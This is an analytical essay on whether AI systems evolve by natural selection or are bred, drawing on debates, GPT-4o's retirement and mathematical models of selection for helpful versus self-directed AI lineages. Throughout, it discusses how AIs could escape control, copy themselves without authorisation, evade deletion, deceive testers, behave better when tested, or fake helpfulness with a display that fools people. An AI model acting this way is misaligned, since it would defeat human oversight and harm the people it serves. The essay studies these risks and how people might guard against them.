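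Theft could cancel the advantage of patience, because savers have more for thieves to take. In the earlier example, the patient trader keeps 99% of its wealth each period and the impatient one keeps 97%. If thieves target the larger fortune and take just over 2% more of it each period than of the smaller one, the patient trader loses its advantage. Competition would then also select for skill at guarding wealth, or at stealing it.

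War can also make patience more dangerous to others. Suppose an agent could spend 50 units of wealth to conquer a neighbour and then collect one unit in every later period. If it is sure to win and, apart from discounting, values every unit equally, an agent with a discount factor of 0.97 would value this income at about 32 units and leave its neighbour alone. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value it at 99 units and attack. Patience can also help agents cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again, but a conquered neighbour can't retaliate later.

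## Are today's AI systems evolving by natural selection or being bred?

A farmer who keeps only the hens that lay well and a fox that catches the slow ones are both selecting among hens, but over generations the farmer's choices will produce hens that lay more eggs, while the fox's hunting will produce hens that run faster.

Companies currently choose which AI models to copy, much as farmers choose which hens to breed. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how long this arrangement will last and whether it will keep AIs docile.

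### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich faulted Hendrycks for using "natural selection" in two senses. They base their own account on the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places each population in a "Darwinian space". The dimensions of this space include how accurately a population's members copy, how far their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. A landscape is smooth if a small change to a creature usually makes only a small difference to its fitness, which lets selection improve a design step by step.

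Wild animals are typical Darwinian populations. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but don't vary. Empires are marginal too, since some outgrow others without producing anything like offspring. Boudry and Friederich see several differences between commercial AI models and the typical cases:

| | Wild animals | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of a change | Small | Often a large redesign |
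| Cause of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Source of inherited traits | Mostly parents | Parents, rivals and published research |
| What selects | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Companies, customers and regulators |

Borrowing from rivals weakens selection. A lineage of birds can't copy a better beak that another lineage evolves, and may die out as a result, but an AI company can adopt a better training method that a rival publishes and stay in business. The method then spreads without the inventor's models replacing its rivals' models, so the values of those models can survive as well.

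Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. Even if all variation were random, selectors with foresight could choose the traits they wanted. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from having puppies, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Other breeders bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to remove AIs that deceive people or seek power. They think this could work even in a fiercely competitive market, as long as customers and regulators want docile AIs.

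Domestication here means that people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates, but today's AI models meet it easily. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich would say that an AI that copied itself without supervision had gone feral. If its copies also varied, they would share Hendrycks's fears. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight behind a high wall for control of a factory, and the winners use it to build more of their own kind.

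They add that an advanced AI that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. It could plan its own changes, so it might direct its evolution better than people have ever directed their own. This is a good reason to expect fewer accidents, but the AI would plan according to its own values, which may not suit people. And if several such AIs competed, the ones whose plans made them spread fastest would still become more common.

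### The warning about evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying, as in domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They say that selfish copying then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

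They are concerned that research is moving from the first scenario towards the second, though they do not claim that AIs already evolve freely. For example, developers now improve prompts and models through repeated rounds of variation and selection, and some agents can reward or deploy themselves.

One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects an agent, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result. The changes can make the agents better at writing code, including the code of later agents. The machine automates the variation, but as Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, people chose the tests that define success. A new agent does well if it fixes software bugs and solves coding problems that people have set.

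The biologists give two reasons why breeders could lose control. One is the traits people select. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps them escape. AI companies select for cognitive ability. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), this will make AIs both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. An AI could do harm without being cleverer than people, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

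Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running on other people's computers, and 100 of them have a quirk that makes them hard to find. Each month, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones, and the survivors of both kinds multiply at the same rate until there are a million again. The elusive copies would make up 0.5% of the population after one month, 20% after two and 93% after three.

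This process can't start while a company holds every copy of a model and can delete them all. The example therefore explains why escaped agents would be hard to eradicate, but not how they would escape.

### Can breeders lose control?

Boudry denies that cognitive ability brings a wish to escape. He says programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can use its skill only on chess. An agent that manages a company's servers could use the same skill to repair a fault or to get around a restriction, so selecting agents that are better at repairs may also make them better at getting around restrictions.

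Dog breeding supports a stronger reply. Breeders selected for obedience as well as for traits unrelated to control. AI companies can do the same if they can tell an obedient model from one that only appears obedient.

In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay and a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their "phenotype" (their outward traits and behaviour). Tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A company that then gives the model a million tasks a day should expect ten such failures daily.

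Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. They shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeding has sometimes gone wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, probably because a dormant gene had become active again. Testing an AI poses a problem that testing a potato doesn't, because an AI that recognises the test may behave better until it is over. Researchers have made some progress in reading what happens inside neural networks, which could eventually let them check more than behaviour.

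MIRI's view is closer to that of the biologists. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, because they reward behaviour without knowing what structures inside the AI produce it. Boudry calls selection blind when nobody has chosen what it favours. AI developers are not blind in that sense, because they know what behaviour they want, but they can't see which values the AI acquires along with that behaviour.

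The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that an AI that can deceive people gains leverage over them, however it acquired that ability, and could use the leverage to acquire other abilities, such as copying itself with variations. Tests have already shown that current AI systems can copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this to evolution, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

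Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. An animal that deceives a predator is more likely to leave offspring, but he says that fooling someone has no effect on whether a deployed model is copied in future. In his view, models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, in which people often deceive each other. When companies notice the behaviour, they train against it.

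A model can imitate deception without having any goal that deception serves, as Boudry rightly says, but the deception can still affect how often a company copies the model. A model that hides a fault from its testers is more likely to reach customers, and one that keeps subscribers by flattering them is more likely to stay on sale. This requires no foresight from the model, just as a moth doesn't need to know why its wings look like bark. Boudry's other requirement, that deceptive models beat honest ones over many generations, is much harder to meet, and nobody in the exchange shows that this has happened.

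### Many breeders

Domestication may also be less orderly than it would be if a single company chose every new model. In a passage Boudry quotes from the PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody controls the copying of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

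Boudry replies that selection by many people with no common plan is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs this way, and their different needs led to very different breeds. He therefore thinks that having a variety of selectors makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, he would blame the company's pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution, as with an addictive cigarette.

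Part of this disagreement is only about words, because addictive chatbots, if they spread, will affect people in the same way whether or not we call their makers breeders. Boudry's argument about variety is more substantial, but it depends on how much the breeders' aims differ. Most platform companies share the aim of getting users to come back, unlike shepherds and hunters, who want different things from a dog.

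The two sides agree more about what to do than their exchange suggests. Boudry expects self-replicating AIs to get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing them. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AIs would help hunt down feral ones. He notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts and that decades of malware have not produced a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues think the stakes are too high to rely on such precedents. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm.

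Boudry finds that principle one-sided because caution can also lead to deaths. He cites countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He also objects to the biologists' question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", because the COVID virus's ancestors had evolved in the wild for a very long time and AI models never have. The biologists reply that they were comparing how people could have acted beforehand. In both cases, they say, the routes to disaster were known and stricter rules could have restricted them.

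### Lewontin's conditions in late 2026

AI models clearly vary, and some leave many more descendants than others. The best records come from open-weight models, because their developers often state which earlier model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these statements to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. The IBM model had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

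Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, which includes labels such as task, language and licence. Models from the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Independent random changes would tend to make siblings less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would drift from the parent in its own direction.

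This happens because developers often make the same changes. Suppose a model's label lists ten languages, and two developers each adapt the model for English and delete the other nine from the label. Their labels now match each other but not the parent's. Laufer and colleagues found a strong trend towards English across the site, and found that licences changed from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms.

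The licences show that a restriction can disappear from a lineage if the people who adapt the models find it inconvenient. A model's refusal to help with certain tasks could disappear in the same way, though these labels are not direct evidence of what a model does, let alone what it values. In the Price equation, much of this change would belong to the transmission term.

According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation, because a single large model can't generate it. This is compatible with the Hugging Face data, because the developers there generate the variation. A small laboratory model in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) does copy itself with heritable variation, but commercial models still depend on people to copy and vary them.

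Who copies a model depends on whether its weights are private. A company that keeps the weights private decides when to release a model, which customers can use it and when to retire it. Customers influence these decisions through what they buy. With an open-weight model, anybody with a suitable computer can make a copy, and the developer can't recall it. People do the selecting in both cases, but one company can stop a lineage only when the weights are private.

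### What selection acts on

Animals have to survive to pass on their genes, so selection gave them strong drives to stay alive. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026) that AI development has no equivalent. Its selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. Gradient descent keeps a change to a network's weights if it reduces errors, and researchers keep an architecture if it learns well. Neither test depends on whether a particular system continues to exist.

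Even a poor set of weights during training also helps gradient descent find a better one, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations. Drexler also points out that many AI applications are combinations of models that run only until a task is finished, so it is hard to say which entity would be trying to survive. He therefore expects self-preservation to appear in AIs only under particular conditions, such as certain kinds of training, and not as the drive that organises everything else.

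But companies also select among finished models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats gradient descent as a model's development, like the growth of an animal from an egg, and looks for natural selection among trained models and their lineages. Lewontin's conditions can hold at this level if descendants inherit enough from their parents.

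Drexler does not deny this, since he compares AI models to domestic animals that people keep because they are useful and pleasing. His argument is a good reason not to expect a language model to fear death as an animal does, but a weaker reason to ignore selection on whole models. A trait that leads a company to keep a model running can spread even if nobody trained the model to stay in existence.

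Natural selection may also have influenced AI values indirectly, through people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes an animal's values as internal substitutes for natural selection. A dislike of bitter berries, like the newborn mouse's hunger, leads the animal to avoid behavior that could kill it. Language models have no bodies to protect, and Heylighen says they take their goals from their users. But they learn from text written by people who fear death and want status, and Drexler warns that they can reproduce these motives when a situation prompts them. He thinks motives learned this way are easier to change than an animal's drives.

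### When does an agent become a lineage?

Heylighen's description fits a chatbot that answers one question and stops better than it fits an agent that keeps changing as it works. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. Its weights may stay the same for much of that time while its instructions evolve. Rana and Singh want regulators to examine the whole system around a model and check for five properties:

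- **Copying:** the system can start new instances of itself.
- **Persistence:** prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes carry over to later versions.
- **Variation:** the system can change these things, for example by rewriting its prompt or building a new tool.
- **Selection:** some versions do better because of rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales or success at avoiding removal.
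- **Access:** the system can act on the world through such things as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

An ordinary business could come close to having all five. Suppose a shop uses ten sales agents that keep notes on what persuades customers and rewrite their own instructions each night. Every Monday the manager copies the agent with the highest sales and deletes the other nine. The agents then have persistence, variation, selection and access to customers, and only the manager's weekly decision keeps them in the breeder scenario. If the manager automates that decision, nobody will be choosing individual agents. They will still be selected for sales, but they may sell in ways the manager would have rejected.

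Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage, including its prompts, memories and tools. They also propose limits, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Rana and Singh call these limits thresholds, but most are rules that a system either follows or breaks, and they don't specify how much variation is too much or how strong selection must be to become dangerous. Their list is still more useful than asking whether AI in general is domesticated, since one company's agents may meet conditions that another's don't.

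AIs also increasingly help make other AIs. Drexler notes that they help design architectures, generate training data and evaluate other systems. These jobs differ in how much influence they give an AI over its successors' values. An AI that suggests a faster chip layout may have none. One that writes training conversations can pass on its own habits, and one that grades a new model's answers partly determines what the new model becomes. Developers who seldom check the grades still control which model they release, but they know less about what they have selected.

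### What customers reward

Customers pay for useful AIs. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day in May 2024 when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text. Companies also have commercial reasons to make models behave well. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has led companies to build better tools for aligning them, and newer models have scored better on tests of alignment.

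But customers can also reward traits that are bad for them, as Hendrycks's example of TikTok suggested. Drexler points to the addiction and political polarisation that social media companies encouraged by optimising for engagement. No AI had to pursue its own goals for this to happen. He worries that people will select AIs that please them but weaken their judgement and abilities. A chatbot that agrees with everything its user says could spread this way even if it were perfectly obedient.

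In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. On 7 August, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), it did so for paying users, some of whom had described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. They called its successors cold and robotic.

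*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main reasons people protested: some had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it and grieved when it disappeared. Many were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found a similar mix of emotional ties, complaints about the replacement and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision. These posts show why people protested but can't establish what most ChatGPT users wanted.

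OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, about six months after first removing it. The model's effect on users had therefore helped to keep it in service, which counts against Boudry's claim that a deployed model's future does not depend on how it influences people. GPT-4o could stay in service without wanting to survive, because people wanted to keep it for the way it behaved. For some of them, this included the warmth that others saw as a fault.

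*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues from the first protests that once many people have become attached to a model, regulators may have lost their chance to control its behaviour effectively. Later events suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for a model that one company controls. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This reduced GPT-4o's use in the conversations where attachment seems most likely to grow. OpenAI also presented a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it gave about two weeks' notice, and this time the protests did not reverse the decision.

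So users' attachment delayed the breeder's decision but did not reverse it. That attachment would have a more lasting effect if OpenAI gave later models GPT-4o's style. OpenAI has a commercial reason to do this, because it has acknowledged that some users preferred how GPT-4o talked, but its concern about emotional reliance is a reason not to. A company that sells AI companions may be much less conflicted, because its income depends on attachment.

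OpenAI could end the dispute because it had never published GPT-4o's weights. If it had, the protesters could have kept their own copies running without persuading anyone. They could also have fine-tuned those copies to be even warmer and shared the versions they liked best.

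## When would selection favour AI agents that help people?

GPT-4o stayed in service for an extra six months because some people liked how it behaved. An agent that helps people might spread in the same way, but helping usually takes resources. If an agent uses computing power on a free clinic, it can't use the same power to run more copies of itself. Selection will therefore favour a helpful agent only if helping brings more resources to that agent, or to others like it, than it uses up. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied when this happens, mostly among people.

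### Preferences that others can see

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the economists' approach in 1992. In this approach, agents do whatever they most want, but the number of successors they leave depends on their material payoff, such as money. An agent that wants only money can leave fewer successors than one that also wants something else, if others can see what each of them wants.

Suppose one agent proposes how to divide $100 and another accepts or refuses. If it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about money will accept $1, so that is all it receives. If everyone knows that a responder would rather get nothing than accept less than $40, it receives $40. Its dislike of unfair offers makes it richer because it never has to refuse one. But if nobody can see its preferences and most responders accept $1, it will be offered $1, refuse and get nothing.

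This advantage is very general. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game, an agent can benefit from some departure from caring only about its own payoff. But the departure need not be kind, since an agent with a reputation for spite may also do well if others give way to it.

If agents can't see each other's preferences and meet partners at random, selection favours selfish ones. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, who published one version of this result in 2007, also found that a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can upset otherwise stable behaviour, even if agents seldom receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal can't do this, however often agents receive it, if the behaviour is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that changed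 its behaviour alone would do worse. If the same holds for AI, occasional reliable information about an agent's values would benefit helpful agents more than constant vague clues.

### When like meets like

Unselfish preferences can survive even when nobody can see them, provided that agents with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, proved that selection then favours a particular mixture of selfishness and morality. An agent with this mixture maximises

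(1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's material payoff if it does *x* and its partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is its payoff if its partner also does *x*. The number κ is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule and does whatever would be best if everyone did the same.

The stable value of κ equals the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another of its own type. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two agents earn 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 2 and the other earns 7. Agents with a κ of up to a quarter never cooperate, and agents with a κ of two thirds or more always do. Agents with a κ of one half cooperate two thirds of the time.

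Copies of a popular AI model would meet each other often, so selection might make them quite moral in this sense. But the formula includes only the payoffs of the agents that meet. If two copies run rival shops, they both do best by charging high prices, so this kind of morality would hurt their customers. Agents that can tell copies from people may also cooperate only with copies.

Letting agents choose their partners probably wouldn't change this. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models agents that carry labels and can leave a partner for a better one. When preferences are private, agents in every stable outcome pair only with others of the same label, and the types that prevail are what the paper calls "parochial efficient". AIs that sorted themselves this way could cooperate very well with each other and still leave people out, just as Hendrycks expects reciprocity among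 AIs to leave people out.

### A model with two populations

These theories describe one population whose members interact with each other, but people and AIs form two populations, and people influence how many copies an AI leaves. Lo and Zhao built a model that includes both populations.

The individual in Lo and Zhao's model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. In each generation, an instance either serves people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or puts all its resources into making more instances, which they call self-directed. Serving people uses a fraction *c* of an instance's resources. The lineage's aligned share is the probability that an instance serves people, and successors inherit this probability.

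In some generations a shock hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then leave successors only if somebody restores them. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. This targeting accuracy is 1 if people restore all the aligned instances and no others, and one half if they choose at random. AIs may also be able to restore themselves. In normal generations, people can reward instances with money, data or hardware, again with accuracy *s*. The average number of successors is then:

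| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | *sh* + *a* | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − *s*)*h* + *a* | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

Human restoration adds *h* successors for each instance that receives it, and the AIs' own restoration adds *a* successors for every instance. A self-directed instance leaves *m* successors in a normal generation without rewards, and *B* is the size of a reward as a fraction of *m*.

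All lineages may well need people, as Butler's machines did, but helping people gives a lineage a competitive advantage only if they treat helpful lineages better than the rest. Suppose one lineage runs a public-health programme, and the healthier population builds 1% more data centres. Every lineage can use the data centres, but only one paid for the programme. Lo and Zhao prove that if people restore and reward instances at random, selection favours an aligned share of zero.

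People can make selection favour helpful agents by rewarding help. In a normal generation, an aligned instance gives up *c* and receives (2*s* − 1)*B* more in rewards, on average, than a self-directed one. If (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, an aligned instance loses nothing overall in normal times and gets extra restoration after a shock, so selection favours lineages that always help. If an instance gives up 10% by helping and people target rewards with 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% is enough. At 60% accuracy, the reward has to be 50%.

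Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness. If people reward the right AIs, selection can favour AIs that help people as though they were relatives.

### Helping as insurance

Helping can also survive when rewards don't make up for the growth it sacrifices, because a shock hits the whole lineage at once. Suppose helping reduces growth by 10%, there are no rewards, and a shock comes in 2% of generations. People restore only aligned instances, and AIs can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock destroys it, while one that always helps survives every shock but grows 10% less in each normal generation. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run helps 20% of the time, which is the chance of a shock (2%) divided by the reduction in growth from helping (10%).

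If 50 generations include one shock, this lineage ends up about 13 times as large as one that always helps and 1.8 times as large as one that helps half the time. The best policy is to keep some reserve for bad rounds because losses compound, as in the Kelly rule for gamblers.

Calling the chance of a shock *p*, the aligned share that selection favours without rewards is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1),

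or zero if this is negative, and it can't exceed one. The first subtraction reflects self-directed instances that people restore by mistake. The other reflects the AIs' ability to restore themselves. Even small amounts of either can remove most of the advantage of helping:

| Targeting accuracy | AIs' own restoration, compared with people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
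| 90% | None | 8% |
| 90% | One tenth | 0% |

Below an accuracy of about 85.5%, selection doesn't favour helping people, even among AIs that can't restore themselves. If AIs' capacity to restore themselves exceeds about a fifth of people's capacity, even perfect accuracy isn't enough. Small rewards can partly offset this. At 90% accuracy with no self-restoration, a reward of 5% raises the aligned share from 8% to 21%.

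The calculation assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently. Copies of the same model may well make the same choice, and then the lineage can't spread its risk. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either always helping or never helping. With the same costs and shocks and no self-restoration, it favours helping only if people's accuracy is above about 99.4%.

The aligned share measures only behaviour, so a lineage of agents that want nothing but paperclips could serve people 20% of the time to ensure that people restore it.

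### AIs that need people less

At present, people repair the data centres, fix the software and decide whether to bring a failed model back. An AI lineage could instead invest in its own recovery, for instance in backup sites or repair robots. At 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, each unit of resources invested in people yields 8*h* units of restoration, where *h* is people's capacity. If investing in its own recovery yields more than this, the lineage does best to stop helping people altogether and insure itself against shocks through its own recovery systems. The change is abrupt because only the more productive form of insurance is worth investing in.

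Growth in AI numbers can have a similar effect without any new technology. Suppose people can provide a fixed total amount of restoration, so each instance gets less as AIs multiply. If people target perfectly and an instance's own capacity is initially 1% of what people offer it, selection favours an aligned share of 19%. Once the AI population has grown just over twentyfold, selection favours no aligned instances. If AIs can keep growing without people, selection never favours helping people again. If they can't, shocks sometimes shrink the population enough to make people's restoration worth earning again.

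### Who will judge the AIs?

Good targeting takes effort, because somebody has to find out which AIs really help people. Suppose a hospital pays for careful audits of its AI agents, and the agents' lineages become more helpful as a result. Hospitals that didn't pay for audits also get more helpful agents and have lower costs.

Lo and Zhao model people as two heritable types, those who target helpful AIs and those who choose AIs at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AIs, those who target leave fewer descendants because only they do the work of targeting. Targeting dies out, and AIs stop helping. In practice, people's habits probably spread more by imitation than by descent, but people would still be just as tempted to leave the work to others.

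Targeting can last if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but it may need a critical mass. In the example without rewards or self-restoration, more than 71% of people would have to target perfectly, with the rest choosing at random, before selection favoured any help. Lo and Zhao conclude that people need institutions that evaluate AIs and direct resources to the helpful ones. A tax could pay for such an institution, so nobody would gain by refusing to contribute.

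Even careful people may target the wrong trait, such as the warmth that users missed in GPT-4o. In Lo and Zhao's model, restoring AIs for being pleasant rather than helpful makes targeting less accurate, just as careless decisions do.

### How much help people need

Selection might favour some help but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances make the human population grow faster and that self-directed ones hold it back, with both effects getting stronger as AIs outnumber people. They don't model how the harm happens, but one possibility is that AIs take land and electricity that people need. If the effects grow without limit, the aligned share must exceed

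harm / (benefit + harm),

where the harm comes from one self-directed instance and the benefit from one aligned instance. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, the required share is one third.

In the example with perfect targeting and self-restoration at a tenth of people's capacity, selection favours a population in which 10% of AI instances are aligned. If AIs can also outgrow people without human help, that share sustains the human population only if a self-directed instance does less than about a ninth as much harm as an aligned one does good. Otherwise the human population eventually declines towards zero, even though selection favours some help throughout.

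AIs that can't restore themselves are less dangerous because, in the model, they can't drive humanity to extinction even if they help too little. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer of these AIs, so shocks reduce the AI population until the human population can recover.

If AIs can restore themselves and people's capacity to restore them grows with human numbers, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52% of them, AIs became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. The timing of the shocks mattered. People flourished in a run with five shocks in the first human generation and declined in a run with only one. Frequent early failures held the AI population back while the human population, and with it the reward for helping, was still growing.

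Nobody has measured the quantities that determine which outcome is more likely. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for them from illustrative ranges. With no rewards or self-restoration, selection favoured a large enough aligned share in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding rewards of 20% raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges, so they aren't estimates of humanity's chances. But the difference suggests that rewarding helpful AIs in normal times could matter more than rescuing them after failures.

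### What happens when controls end

People can also control AIs by refusing to deploy or copy them. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces the number of successors of any instance people judge to be self-directed. A harsher penalty is not always better. Suppose people misjudge one instance in ten, and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. An instance can also use 15% of its resources to put on a display that always fools people, or 20% to copy itself where people have no control.

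Genuine helpers grow fastest with a 30% penalty, but impostors grow fastest with a 90% penalty, because helpers suffer the full penalty whenever people misjudge them. In this example, selection favours genuine help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If people judged agents more accurately, this range would widen, since fewer helpers would be penalised by mistake.

Helpful AIs that succeed under human control may not keep succeeding once that control ends. Suppose people then restore AIs at random and offer no rewards, and helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation. Over 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never does, falls to about 8% of its starting value. The decline can be slower if people still favour helpful AIs somewhat. In Lo and Zhao's three simulated populations, the average aligned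 share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation without controls, although selection was moving the aligned shares towards 48%, 38% and 20%.

Reliable AI could also weaken people's ability to impose controls. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to people who keep the skills to manage without AI. Suppose these people usually have 30% fewer descendants than others, but in 6% of human generations AI fails and only people with the skills have any descendants. Selection then favours only a 20% chance of keeping the skills. If failures become rarer, fewer people stay independent enough to refuse AIs that don't help them.

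### Learning people's rules, and unlearning them

In Lo and Zhao's model, each lineage inherits a fixed chance of helping, but real agents also learn from what people reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers an agent that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, someone may urgently ask an assistant for a document that it should keep confidential. In each generation, people reward one of the two choices, and only the copies that made that choice leave successors.

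If people reward finishing the task in 80% of generations, a lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time they reward following the rule instead. The fastest-growing lineage is one in which 80% of copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time. This result depends on people rewarding the same choice for every copy in a generation. If each customer judged a different copy independently, a lineage would grow fastest by always finishing the task.

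An agent that chooses by giving fixed weights to the task and the rule will break even a rule that people never want broken, if the task has any weight and is valuable enough. Brennan and colleagues compare this agent with one that counts how often people have rewarded each choice in each kind of situation. The second agent's behaviour gradually comes to match what people reward, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization. If people reward flattery, this agent learns to flatter as readily as it learns to keep secrets.

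Later training can reverse what the agent has learned. Suppose it starts with no preference and meets the same situation 100 times, and people reward the rule every time. Developers then move it to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. After *k* more encounters, its chance of breaking the rule is

(1 + *k*)/(102 + *k*),

which reaches one half after 100 encounters. Trouble starts much sooner, however. If an evaluator checks one copy's choice at each encounter, the first violation is more likely than not to occur within 12. If people had rewarded the rule 1,000 times, reversal would take 1,000 encounters, but the first violation would probably come within 37. An agent that forgets is easier still to corrupt. If each encounter moves its chance of finishing the task a tenth of the way towards the latest verdict, its preference reverses within seven encounters, however long people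 trained it.

Small neural networks showed a similar pattern when Brennan and colleagues trained them to predict which choice people would reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke people's rules about 12% of the time after about 21 encounters with each situation in the test environment. Networks that trained only on the latest example broke the rules more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters with each situation. The researchers have proposed an experiment with language models, which are far more complex than these networks, but have not yet run it.

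Developers could instead make it impossible for an agent to break a particular rule, whatever it experiences. This protects the rule from later training, but the agent can't learn that the rule is wrong. If people reward breaking the rule in 5% of the situations where it applies, the agent's lineage survives an average of only 20 such situations.

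## What have experiments with competing and evolving agents found?

Programs that copy themselves and compete have often evolved strategies that nobody expected, whereas a mathematical model of selection can include only the strategies its designers thought of.

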